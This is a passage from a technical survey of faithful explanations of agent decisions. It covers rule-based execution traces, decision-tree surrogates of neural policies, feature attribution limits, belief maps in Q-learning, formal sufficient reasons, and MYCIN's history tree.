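# Faithful Explanations of Agent Decisions: Symbolic Agents That Report Their Own Reasoning and Neural Policies Explained After the Fact

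## What a faithful explanation is, and which model is being explained

In artificial intelligence, an *agent* is a program or robot that observes its surroundings and acts on them. An explanation of an agent's action is *faithful* if it correctly reports what produced the decision. Engineers need faithful explanations to find faults, investigators need them after a collision, and people affected by a decision may need them to contest it. Some agents choose by running explicit rules or plans, and a record of the run can serve as the explanation. Others choose with a neural network, so the explanation must come from a second program that analyzes the network or from words the network itself generates. The problem dates back to the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which applied hand-written rules to tasks such as medical diagnosis. It has returned with robots and language models because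 people cannot simply read their inner workings.

An agent's *policy* maps its observations to its actions. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, writes the simplest kind as a function, $\pi(s) = a$, which takes a state $s$ and returns an action $a$. A policy may also return a probability for each action. The definition covers both a page of rules and a network with billions of weights, because it doesn't specify how the policy computes $a$ from $s$. Most of the trouble with explanations arises because two policies can agree on every state anyone has tried but compute their actions differently.

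### Three versions of one robot

Suppose a delivery robot stops at the kerb of a crossing. A van is approaching from the left, and the pedestrian light is red. The customer, who is tracking the robot on a phone, asks why it has stopped.

In one version, the rule robot, the software keeps a list of statements it treats as true (its beliefs), such as "at kerb" and "vehicle approaching, 18 metres", and a list of rules, such as "at a kerb, if a vehicle is approaching within 30 metres, stop". An *inference engine*, the program that applies the rules to the current beliefs, finds that this rule matches and sends the stop command. An agent that works this way is a *symbolic agent*. While the engine runs, it can write an *execution trace*, a time-stamped record of the conditions it checked, the rule it used and the command it sent. Translating that trace into English gives the customer the answer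 that a vehicle was approaching. The answer doesn't mention the red light because no rule the engine used refers to it.

Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Kintsugi*, built a working agent on this plan for household tasks in a text simulation and for simulated robot arms. It computes each action as $a_t = E(K, s_t, g)$, where $K$ is a knowledge base of rules and other entries, $s_t$ is the current state, $g$ is the goal, and $E$ is a deterministic program that executes the entries. The trace of an action is the set of entries in $K$ that $E$ used to pick it. For example, one entry makes the agent open a closed cabinet when it is in front of the cabinet and holding the object that belongs inside. Perception and motor skills lie outside $K$. The same is true of the rule robot, whose belief about the van probably came from a neural network attached to a camera. The robot's trace explains well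 how that belief led to the stop, but it doesn't cover how the pixels led to the belief.

The network robot has no rules. A neural network uses several million learned numbers (the weights) to turn camera images into scores for *go*, *stop* and *turn back*, and the robot stops because *stop* scores highest. This is a *neural policy*. An engineer can print every number in the calculation, but none has a label such as "van". To answer the customer, somebody has to apply a further method, perhaps a *saliency map*, which colours the parts of the image whose change would most affect the output, or a language model that looks at the scene and writes a sentence. The result is a *post hoc explanation*, which is produced by a separate process from the one that made the decision. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) points out that post hoc methods can explain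 a decision without following the reasoning that led to it. This makes them easy to reuse on other agents, but it also means their faithfulness is always an open question.

For the tree robot, engineers run the network through thousands of simulated crossings, record what it does at each, and fit a decision tree, which is a flow chart of tests, to the records. At the crossing with the van, the tree checks whether a vehicle is within 25 metres and, because one is, gives the answer "stop". Any customer could follow that. Whether it is the reason the robot stopped depends on whether the engineers have loaded the tree into the robot or left the network steering, and nobody can tell which from the tree.

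### Which artefact selects the actions

The *deployed model* is the one that selects the agent's actions in use. If the tree controls the robot, the tree is the deployed model and its path produced the stop. The network then matters only to how the tree was made. If the network still controls the robot, the tree is a *surrogate*, a simpler model that imitates the network, and its path is a hypothesis about why the robot stopped, since the network may have stopped for another reason, such as the red light.

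The field's vocabulary tends to obscure which model chooses the agent's actions. In a review of more than 250 papers, Saulières separates 54 works that learn a readable policy directly from 34 that learn a readable surrogate of an opaque one. The label "surrogate" describes how a model was made and leaves open whether it controls the agent. The surrogates include VIPER, a tree-extraction method that Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. They extracted trees to run as policies that were simple enough for a computer to prove things about. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, also fit a tree to an agent's observed behaviour, but they use it only to supply a path that a language model turns into prose, never to choose actions.

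A decision tree can be a good controller but a poor explanation of the network it was distilled from. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, trained a network to relieve overloaded lines in a small simulated grid by switching connections at substations, then distilled it into a tree with 100 leaves. The tree chose the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states, and it kept the grid running for the full three simulated weeks in 59 of 100 episodes, against 37 for the network. The network's choices depended mainly on how heavily loaded the lines were, while the tree's depended mainly on which equipment was connected to which busbar. Dmitruka and Freivalds intend the tree to be the controller, and in that role a path through it accurately explains each switching decision. If an operator were given the same path as an explanation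 of the network's decision, it would be wrong about the action in about one test state in five, and quite possibly wrong about the reasons in many of the others.

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, keep the networks as the policies and use trees to study them. Their simulated drones search a grid for targets while exchanging messages. Trees fitted to the five-drone networks matched their actions 97.9% of the time. Farooq and Iqbal built a formal model from the trees and ran a model checker, a program that computes how likely such a model is to break a stated requirement. It computed a 0.3% chance of a collision. To extend this result to the networks, their general argument adds the disagreement rate for every step of an episode. This gives an upper limit on the probability of $0.003 + 200 \times 0.021$,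 or about 4.2, which they call vacuous. They rely on simulation instead, where the networks collided in 0.2% of runs. This is decent evidence that the networks are about as safe as the trees, but no evidence that a drone turned left for the reason in the tree.

Cao and colleagues compared two ways of using a symbolic agent's knowledge base. When their program executed the finished knowledge base, the agent solved all of the household games. When they pasted the knowledge base into a language model's prompt and let the language model choose the actions, the success rate fell to 50%. The rules were the same, but the deployed model had changed. An entry that had helped cause the agent's actions was now text that the language model might or might not have used.

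### Faithful, plausible, correct, and high in fidelity

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, gave the field's usual statement of the difference between plausible and faithful explanations. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. The terms are older (they trace "faithful interpretability" to 1985), but they found that many papers conflated the two, which they considered dangerous. In their example, a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation, and assumes that the explanation is the model's actual reasoning. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still makes the same distinction, and adds that researchers can assess faithfulness only through proxies because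 nobody observes a language model's decision process directly.

If tests have shown that the network robot stopped for the red light, the explanation "It stopped because a van was coming" is plausible but unfaithful. A faithful explanation can also be unconvincing, or even impossible to follow. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that one can always compute the rules that led to an action in a VIPER tree, but that no person could work through them unaided when the tree is deep. The trees in the drone study have around 1,800 internal nodes each.

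Faithfulness is also separate from correctness. If the rule robot's camera mistakes a van painted on a hoarding for a real one, the trace will contain "vehicle approaching" and the robot will stop by mistake. The explanation will still be faithful, which makes it useful to the engineer who has to fix the camera. The reverse case is harder to notice. A van really is coming and the network is right to stop, but the explanation gives the van as the reason when it played no part in the network's decision. This is why Jacovi and Goldberg advise against scoring faithfulness with reference answers written by people. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports such a score for a language-model policy. Agreement between the policy's stated reasons and the reference labels rose from 0.378 to 0.474 after reinforcement learning, but the paper warns that agreement alone does not establish that the text reflects the computation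 behind the decision.

*Fidelity* is the easiest property to confuse with faithfulness, partly because some writers use the words interchangeably. In the narrower sense it applies to a describing model $T$ and a deployed model $\pi$, and it is the share of test inputs on which the two give the same output:

$$\text{Fidelity}(T,\pi) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \mathbf{1}[T(x) = \pi(x)]$$

Here $D$ is the set of test inputs, and the bracket is 1 when the outputs match and 0 when they differ. A model can have high fidelity without being faithful. If the light is red at nearly every test crossing where a vehicle is near, and green at nearly every other, a tree that tests for vehicles may agree on 98% of inputs with a network that responds to the light. A one-line model, "stop if the light is red, otherwise go", may give the true cause of this particular stop but have low fidelity, because it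 leaves out the dogs, prams and potholes that also make the network stop.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a public case of the same confusion. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Their model depended on race, and they concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race could reproduce the scores of one that does not. She leaves open what COMPAS actually computes. Inferring how a model reasons from the fidelity of its explanation requires what Jacovi and Goldberg call the model assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They list it as an assumption researchers rely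 on, but it is false in general.

Rudin goes further and argues that a post hoc explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the original completely, it would equal the original, and one could throw the original away, which is what loading the tree into the robot does. She recommends deploying models that people can read instead. Jacovi and Goldberg reply that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs testing like any other. Their example is attention, a component of language models whose weights look like a record of what mattered but often may not be one. The two positions are closer than they sound, because a tree or rule list that is the whole policy leaves no other route from input to action, whereas attention is one readable part of a large unreadable calculation. Where only approximation is possible, Jacovi and Goldberg expect strict faithfulness to be unattainable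 and call for judging it by degree, so that an explanation can be faithful enough for particular inputs and a particular purpose.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers a rival definition, under which an explanation is faithful if it helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. This makes faithfulness measurable. How far the definition departs from the older one depends on which inputs the tester picks. For example, the vehicle tree would pass if tested on ordinary crossings but fail if tested on a red light with an empty road.

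### Four questions about one stop

Someone who asks why an agent stopped may want to know any of several things, and a faithful answer to one may not answer another.

If someone wants to know which steps ran, the rule robot's trace is the answer. The complete answer for the network robot is a list of several million multiplications, which is perfectly faithful but useless to the customer.

Someone may also ask what would have changed the action. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, concludes from work in philosophy and psychology that when people ask why something happened, they usually mean why it happened instead of something else. A *contrastive explanation* answers that question. One way to find it is an *intervention*, such as removing the van from the scene, leaving everything else unchanged, and running the policy again. This works on any of the three robots.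 *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) builds on this method because it reports the model's actual decision in the edited state rather than an estimate. The paper also notes that the result holds only for that edit, and that an edit is inconclusive if it changes several things at once or creates an impossible scene.

Asking what an agent expected to achieve means asking about its goals. This question suits a *BDI agent*, a symbolic agent whose program contains beliefs, desires (its goals) and intentions (the plans it has adopted). Sado and colleagues illustrate the difference between explaining an action by a belief and by a goal with a boy who opens a window. He may have done so because he believed someone was outside or because he wanted to see who it was. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) builds its answers from time-stamped desires, beliefs and "valuings", which are roughly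 the agent's preferences among its options. The rule robot could have a stored goal such as "deliver the groceries undamaged". The network robot had a reward only during training. Unless somebody finds a goal represented inside the network, the explanation "to protect the groceries" describes what its designers wanted.

Finally, someone may ask why the rule, or the training, was a good idea. An engineer may have worked out the 30 metres in the rule from braking distances but written only the number into the program. Swartout's *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* identified this gap in the expert systems of its day. Translating code or traces into English explained what a program did but could not justify it, because the knowledge needed to justify it was used only in writing the program and never went into the code. Neural policies have the same gap, because they don't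 include the reasons for choosing their reward and training data.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A proof covers every case its assumptions allow, but only for the artefact named in the theorem. An execution trace written by the engine itself is the best evidence of which steps ran, but it cannot show that the agent's beliefs were true or that its rules were good. In controlled tests of saliency maps and surrogates, a single counterexample shows that a method is not faithful on every input, but a pass applies only to the inputs tested. Interventions inside a network can establish that one component affects the action, though other components may also matter.

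An agent's *stated reasoning* is the text in which a language-model agent gives its reasons. The obvious check is whether this text is consistent with what the agent does. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) show in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* that for driving models this consistency is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. A model can describe a fallen tree and a planned lane change, then make that change, without using the text to compute the manoeuvre. A stronger test is to remove the tree from the image and see whether the car goes straight on.

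Studies of people usefully measure whether explanations convince or help, but they don't measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust it, though every highlight would be false. Accident investigations and the records of deployed systems come closest to the conditions in which explanations matter, but they are few, they start from failures, and they can draw only on what somebody arranged to record beforehand.

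## What can be proved about explaining a policy

Engineers who explain a symbolic agent by its execution trace rely on three premises. First, the inference engine acts only through steps that it records, so no other code can send a command. Second, the record is complete, including every condition the engine checked and the rule it used. Third, the explanation adds nothing to the record. If all three hold, every step in the explanation really ran, and nothing outside the record helped choose the action. This follows from how the program works and doesn't require an experiment.

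Any of the premises can fail. A safety override in the motor controller may stop a robot without involving the engine, a programmer may forget to log one branch of the code, and a language model that rewrites the trace in friendlier English may add a reason that was not in the trace. Engineers can look for such faults by reading the code, but they cannot read a network's weights in the same way. The ban on additions also does not rule out omissions, so an explanation can consist entirely of true entries and still lack the one the listener needed.

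Even when the premises hold, the conclusion covers only which steps ran. It is easy to take it for something stronger.

### Two rules that would both have braked

Suppose a car has this list of rules, and its engine tries them in order and stops at the first match:

1. If an obstacle is near, brake.
2. If the car is over the speed limit, brake.
3. Otherwise, keep going.

The car is speeding towards an obstacle. Rule 1 matches, the car brakes, and the trace records "obstacle near: true; rule 1; brake". The explanation "it braked because an obstacle was near" is faithful, since rule 1 did run and send the command. But if the engine runs again without the obstacle, rule 2 matches and the car still brakes. A passenger who took the explanation to mean that the car would otherwise have kept going would be wrong. The trace doesn't show this, because the engine never reached rule 2 and so never recorded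 the speed.

Philosophers call this pattern preemption, in which one cause produces an effect that a second cause would have produced in its absence. It is a gap in the argument from traces, but an engineer can easily fill it by copying the agent's beliefs, deleting "obstacle near", and running the engine on the edited copy. For a symbolic agent, the trace shows which rule ran, and the rerun shows whether the obstacle made a difference.

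The condition of the rule that fired may also fail to guarantee the action. Suppose the list had a new first rule telling the car to keep going if an ambulance is close behind. When the car brakes, the trace still shows that "obstacle near" triggered the braking, but an obstacle is no longer enough, because there must also be no ambulance close behind. *No silver bullet* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2023) works through a less obvious case with six yes/no inputs. The rule that fires requires inputs 2, 4 and 6 to be "yes". Those values don't guarantee the outcome, because switching inputs 1 and 3 to "yes" would make an earlier rule fire and reverse it. The outcome is guaranteed when input 3 is "no" and inputs 4 and 6 are "yes". This reason includes input 3, which the fired rule never tests, and omits input 2, which the rule does test.

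A complete trace would at least contain the failed test of the earlier rule. But in another of Marques-Silva and Ignatiev's examples, the reason depends on a later rule that no trace of the run could contain. That rule would have given the same answer if the fired rule had failed.

### Readable models and short reasons

Logicians call a set of inputs a *sufficient reason* for a decision if keeping those inputs at their current values guarantees the same decision, whatever happens to the others. In a decision tree, the path from the root to the answer is always sufficient, but it often includes unnecessary tests. For example, a small tree for the delivery robot might first test whether a vehicle is near and stop the robot if one is. If not, it tests the light and stops the robot if the light is red. On an empty road with a red light, the path contains two tests, "no vehicle" and "red light".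 But the red light is sufficient by itself, because the robot would also stop if a vehicle were near. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) reports an unneeded test of this kind in one of the three paths of a tiny textbook tree.

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) show in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* that a path through a decision tree can include many tests its prediction doesn't need. They examined a tree that predicts the results of noughts-and-crosses games, built by software designed to find the smallest accurate trees. One path tests five features of the board. When they fixed two of the features and tried all eight combinations of the other three, the prediction never changed, so three of the five tests, or 60% of the path, were unnecessary. They also prove that, for some functions, even a tree of the smallest possible size must have paths arbitrarily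 longer than the reason for the prediction. Their algorithms remove the redundant tests in polynomial time, so the work grows at a manageable rate with the size of the tree.

Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. A tree's path is still a faithful explanation. The robot looked for a vehicle before it looked at the light, so the longer path accurately records what ran, and the trimmed version leaves out a step. The designer has to decide whether the user wants the steps or the shortest set of conditions that guarantees the decision, because one sentence often can't give both.

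Trimming a path produces a reason from which no further input can be dropped. A shorter reason may still exist, but finding the shortest is much harder. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) proved how hard several such problems are for three types of model with yes/no inputs: decision trees, perceptrons (which compare one weighted sum with a threshold) and multilayer neural networks.

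| Question about a decision | Decision tree | Perceptron | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most *k* inputs reverse it? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Is this set of inputs a sufficient reason? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most *k* inputs? | NP-complete | polynomial | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many settings of the rest give "yes"? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

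"Polynomial" marks the questions a computer can answer efficiently. Computer scientists believe that no efficient method exists for the NP-complete and coNP-complete ones, and that the $\Sigma_2^p$ and #P entries are harder still. Networks are the hardest to explain, or tied for hardest, in every row, which supports the usual view that they are hard to interpret. But the shortest reason for a decision is hard to find even in a tree, the standard example of a readable model, and whether trees or perceptrons are easier to explain depends on the question. Barceló and colleagues also found, under a further assumption, that the minimum-change question is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extends the approach from single decisions to explanations of a whole model.

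These are worst-case results, and Barceló and colleagues don't claim that computational difficulty is the right definition of interpretability. Practical cases are often easier. For ordered rule lists, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev prove that deciding whether any change of inputs would alter the prediction is NP-complete, but they report that existing logic solvers compute explanations for these lists efficiently in practice. Still, the results show that a person can't always get a short, correct reason from a readable model by looking at it.

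### Does a perfect explanation replace the model?

Rudin argues that an explanation either disagrees with the black box in some cases or makes the black box unnecessary. She considers even rare disagreement a problem, because if a tenth of the explanations are wrong, a user who can't tell which ones has no grounds for trusting any of them.

The other half of the dilemma is weaker, because a model that always agrees with the original may still reach its outputs differently. Suppose a single rule, "if an obstacle is near or the car is over the speed limit, brake", replaced the car's two braking rules. The new program would give the same output in every situation, but it would take different steps, and its trace would never show that rule 1 ran rather than rule 2. An engineer could swap one program for the other, but couldn't treat the steps of one as a report of the steps of the other. Rudin's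 objection to the COMPAS analysis rests on the same point. Her practical advice still holds, since there is little reason to keep the network in control if a readable model matches it everywhere.

Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong also depends on treating an explanation as a model of everything the policy does, which is roughly how her paper defines the word. She would prefer to call such imitations "summaries of predictions". The statement "With an obstacle near, this car brakes at any speed" is exactly true of the original two-rule program, though it predicts nothing about other situations and could not replace the program. Her claim therefore applies to surrogates for a whole policy and not to partial statements about it.

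*Interpretable machine learning for genomics*, a review of methods for that field, also makes a practical objection, that many real problems have no adequate readable model. It cites an argument by Watson and colleagues that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best results on average, even if it is opaque. Rudin answers that the supposed loss of accuracy is mostly a myth when the data consist of meaningful features. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%, and being able to read the models helped her team find errors in the data, which improved the predictions far more. She concedes that deep learning has brought large gains in computer vision, although she thinks some readability is possible there without losing accuracy. This concession matters more than the grid example for the many robots that choose their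 actions from camera images.

### What a score for each input leaves open

Many post hoc methods avoid building a second model and instead give every input a score for its contribution to the output. This is *feature attribution*. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit on what anybody can infer from such scores. It applies to methods with two properties, which the popular methods SHAP and Integrated Gradients both have. A method is *complete* if the scores add up to the difference between the model's output on this input and its average output on a set of comparison inputs, called the baseline:

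$$\sum_j \Phi(f,\mu,x)_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu} f(X)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ the input, $\mu$ the baseline and $\Phi_j$ the score of input $j$. A method is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of functions, one for each input, every input gets the score it would have received alone.

The difficulty arises even in a network with a single input, such as one that turns the distance to an obstacle into a braking score. Suppose the obstacle is 10 metres away and the baseline is an obstacle at 50 metres. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the score at 10 metres minus the score at 50. If a network gives 0.6 at every distance, its attribution is zero. A second network also gives 0.6 at 10 and 50 metres, so its attribution is zero too, but around 10 metres its score rises steeply as the obstacle gets closer and falls steeply as it moves away. An engineer who reads zero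 as "distance doesn't matter here" is right about the first network but badly wrong about the second.

The theorem generalizes this. Suppose a user wants to tell two kinds of local behaviour apart, such as a score that rises with an input and one that falls. *Sensitivity* and *specificity* are the chances of identifying each kind correctly, taking the worst case over all models of that kind. For any test that uses only a complete and linear attribution,

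$$\text{Specificity} \le 1 - \text{Sensitivity}$$

A user who ignores the model and flips a coin does equally well. The proof assumes that the input can vary around its current value and that part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood that interests the user. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any chosen behaviour inside that neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition. One can then give the attribution any value by adjusting the model's behaviour far from the input, without changing its behaviour inside the neighbourhood.

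The theorem does not apply to linear models, whose behaviour attribution methods recover exactly. The plain gradient also works for sufficiently small changes. The theorem concerns the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in simple models and trained networks. In one simple family of curves, the sign of the attribution contradicts the local slope for between a quarter and a half of the models. On networks they trained on eight standard datasets, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Those networks were predictors and image classifiers, but the mathematics applies equally to the scores a policy gives its actions. Later sections cover the measured failures of saliency maps on agents.

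Their alternative is to repeatedly change the input and rerun the model. If a small change in an input can cause only a limited change in the output, enough runs will show whether the input matters. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a network's dependence on a group of ten inputs more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the method is impractical for examining every pixel of a camera image. It is better suited to specific questions, such as whether a watermark or a traffic light affects the output.

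When two inputs nearly always occur together, as a red light and a passing vehicle might in the robot's training data, equally accurate networks can differ in which one they rely on more. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful to each model, stable across models, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of inputs. The core proof derives a contradiction in four lines, and the proof checker Lean has verified it. The conflict arises because one ranking has to cover several models, so an engineer with a single deployed network can give up stability and still study what that network does.

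### Why a value does not reveal the intended path

Another limitation of attribution is that it may show which features influenced an agent's action but not how the action serves the agent's long-term objective (Baier, Keane and colleagues, 2026, *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*). A symbolic planner stores its plan, so an engineer can look up what was supposed to happen next. Many agents that learn by trial and error store only a number for each choice. This number, the *Q-value* $Q(s,a)$, estimates the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing well afterwards.

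Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, use a tiny decision chain to show what the number leaves out. The agent starts in $s_0$. Action $a_0$ takes it to $s_1$ and action $a_1$ takes it to $s_2$, with no reward for either move. From $s_1$, $a_0$ earns 2 and $a_1$ earns 1. From $s_2$ it is the other way round: $a_1$ earns 2 and $a_0$ earns 1. The episode then ends. An agent that plays well collects 2 on either route, so

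$$Q(s_0,a_0) = Q(s_0,a_1) = 2$$

Someone who sees only that the start has a value of 2 can't tell whether the agent expects to pass through $s_1$ or $s_2$. From this, Yau and colleagues prove that when several optimal policies exist, nobody can reliably recover the intended outcome from the values after training.

Their remedy is to record the missing information while the agent learns. Alongside the Q-values, the agent keeps a *belief map* $\mathbf{H}(s,a)$, a table of how often it expects to visit each later combination of state and action. Ordinary Q-learning adjusts a value after every step by

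$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b)\right)$$

where $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the state that follows, $b$ ranges over the actions available there, $\alpha$ sets how far the value moves towards the new estimate, and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. The belief map gets a matching adjustment:

$$\mathbf{H}(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{H}(s,a) + \alpha\left(\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma\,\mathbf{H}(s',b^*)\right)$$

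Here $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$ is a table with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else, and $b^*$ is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state. Where the Q-value adds up rewards, the map adds up visits. If $\mathbf{R}$ is the table of rewards, multiplying each expected visit by its reward and summing gives back the value:

$$\operatorname{vec}(\mathbf{H}(s,a))^\top \operatorname{vec}(\mathbf{R}) = Q(s,a)$$

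The proof is by induction. The equation holds at the start because both tables are zero, and each update preserves it because it blends old and new entries in the same proportions on both sides. Once the agent has learned the chain, the two actions in $s_0$ have equal values but different maps. The map $\mathbf{H}(s_0,a_0)$ contains a visit to $s_1$ followed by $a_0$, while $\mathbf{H}(s_0,a_1)$ contains a visit to $s_2$ followed by $a_1$.

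A map can satisfy the equation and still be wrong. If someone swapped the two maps in this example, each would still multiply out to 2. The maps are trustworthy because the agent built them from the same experiences, in the same order, as its values. In that respect a belief map resembles an execution trace, except that it records learning rather than the choice of a single action.

Yau and colleagues conclude that no post hoc method could generate explanations of this kind, which is more than the proof supports. They state that they are not trying to understand the internal computations that produce a Q-value, so the theorem doesn't address whether researchers can find a mechanism inside a network. The proof also depends on ties between optimal policies, and it assumes the explainer has very little information. Anyone who has the full table of Q-values and knows where each action leads can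 see that an agent in $s_1$ will choose $a_0$, because a Q-value of 2 is higher than 1. That leaves only the tie at $s_0$, which the agent breaks arbitrarily, so before it moves there may be no intention to recover.

The experience behind the values does disappear after training. Yau and colleagues trained one blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of past games. It tended to stop drawing cards too early, and its belief map showed that this was because it expected to go bust more often than it should have. Simulating its future games shows what will happen to the agent, which can differ from what it learned to expect. In a simulated taxi task, the maps for the best and second-best actions revealed two equally good policies. The guarantee covers only agents that store their values in a table. A deep network starts from random weights, so the proof by induction has no base case, and Yau and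 colleagues warn that the method could attribute the wrong intention to such an agent.

### Proofs about what a neural policy needs

None of these results stops an engineer from proving things about one network's decisions. Selvey, Grastien and Thiébaux (2023), in *Formal Explanations of Neural Network Policies for Planning*, compute sufficient reasons for the actions of a neural policy, with a guarantee. Their explanation of action $a$ is a partial description $z$ of the current state such that the policy $\pi$ chooses $a$ in every state that fits the description:

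$$\forall s \in S:\; z \subseteq s \Rightarrow \pi(s) = a$$

The search starts from the complete state, which trivially guarantees the action, and deletes one fact at a time. After each deletion, a solver takes the network as a set of equations and looks for a state that fits the remaining facts but leads to a different action. The search restores the fact if the solver finds such a state and leaves it out if none exists. At the end, every remaining fact is necessary to the guarantee.

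An agent's plan may contain dozens of actions, and a description of the starting state should account for all of them. Putting many copies of the network into one solver problem soon becomes impractical. Selvey and colleagues prove that one can instead carry the partial description forward through each action and check each step separately. The number of solver calls is then at most the number of actions times the number of facts.

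The running example is a traveller called Yvette, who has to pay a toll. If she has neither a pass nor cash, her policy is to go to a cash machine, then withdraw cash if the day is sunny or buy a pass online if it isn't. The algorithm can delete "Friday" from the explanation because the plan doesn't depend on it. When it deletes "sunny", the solver finds a rainy day on which the plan changes, so "sunny" has to stay. The explanation thus shows that the policy depends on the weather, which Yvette might reasonably question. If she already has both a pass and cash, either is a sufficient reason for driving straight to the toll gate, so both explanations are correct.

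On four planning tasks, Selvey and colleagues obtained explanations smaller than the full input. For a robot that moves balls between rooms, most explanations needed only about a quarter of the facts. They explained 93% of the problems in that task, with plans of up to 41 actions, within a limit of four hours each. The other tasks were small too: sliding puzzles on a two-by-two grid, parking problems with two cars, and stacks of at most ten blocks. They used sparse networks because ordinary versions were too large for the solver. The method also assumes a known symbolic model of the world in which every action has a fixed, certain effect. It is far from being able to explain a policy that drives a car from camera images.

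*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) searches through states, without using a surrogate or looking inside the policy. In small discrete environments, its exact search finds the connected region around the current state where the action stays the same, and the smallest changes to the state that would alter the action. For the speeding car, these changes would expose the preemption, because the smallest change that stops the braking both removes the obstacle and reduces the speed.

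*Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) argues that explanations of this kind remain useful even for a policy proved safe, since users who can't ask why it acts as it does may not trust a regulator's guarantee.

A proved sufficient reason is faithful to the policy as a function from states to actions. It can't show how the network computed the function, because the definition mentions only $s$ and $\pi(s)$. If two policies choose the same action in every state, any sufficient reason for one is a sufficient reason for the other, even if they work differently. Suppose a network has learned to brake exactly as the two-rule car does. For the speeding car, a solver could prove that the obstacle is sufficient and that the speed is also sufficient, but neither proof would show whether the network's computation used the obstacle, the speed or some mixture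 of the two. The solver's equations include the value of every neuron, but the solver uses these values only to work out which actions are possible, and they don't appear in the explanation. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023), which computes similar explanations for multi-step runs of simple learned controllers, leaves the features in hidden layers to future work. Researchers who want to know how the network computed its action have to intervene inside it, where several mechanisms may fit the same behaviour.

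## Expert systems that explained their conclusions

MYCIN was one of the first programs to explain its conclusions from an execution trace. Researchers at Stanford University built this expert system in the 1970s to help physicians identify the bacteria causing an infection and choose antibiotics. It gave advice but did not act on its own. Its explanations began as a debugging aid. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* recounts that Edward Shortliffe, one of the developers, added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The team then realized that an English version would also help physicians see why the program had asked them a question.

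*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes the facility that grew out of this command. MYCIN's rules used only about 60 building blocks, and the programmers gave each one an English template with blanks to fill. In English, Rule 009 is that if an organism's gram stain is negative and its shape is a coccus (a sphere), there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it is *Neisseria*. The 0.8 is a *certainty factor*, which measures how strongly to believe the conclusion if the conditions definitely hold.

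### A record of goals and failed clauses

MYCIN worked backwards from its goals. To identify an organism, its rule interpreter (the inference engine) could ask the user or try the rules that draw conclusions about identity. If a rule depended on something unknown, finding that out became a new goal. MYCIN recorded the process in a *history tree*. The entry for each goal shows the question put to the user, the rules tried and, for a rule that failed, the reason. Scott and colleagues print part of one:

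- Goal: identity of organism 1. Question 7 to the user. Rule 009 failed at clause 1; Rule 003 succeeded.
  - Goal: gram stain of organism 1. Question 11 to the user. No rules.
  - Goal: category of organism 1. Rule 037 succeeded.
    - Goal: whether the infection was hospital-acquired. Question 15 to the user. No rules.

Reading the tree upwards from the last line shows the purpose of question 15. Rule 037 uses the answer to determine the organism's category, and Rule 003 uses that category to determine the organism's identity.

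The entry for Rule 009 seems to give the wrong clause as the one that failed. Clause 1 requires a negative gram stain, which the user had already reported in answer to question 11 of the dialogue printed with the tree. Clause 2 should have failed instead, because it requires a coccus and the organism is a rod. A reader can catch the error because the record identifies a specific clause.

### Asking WHY and HOW

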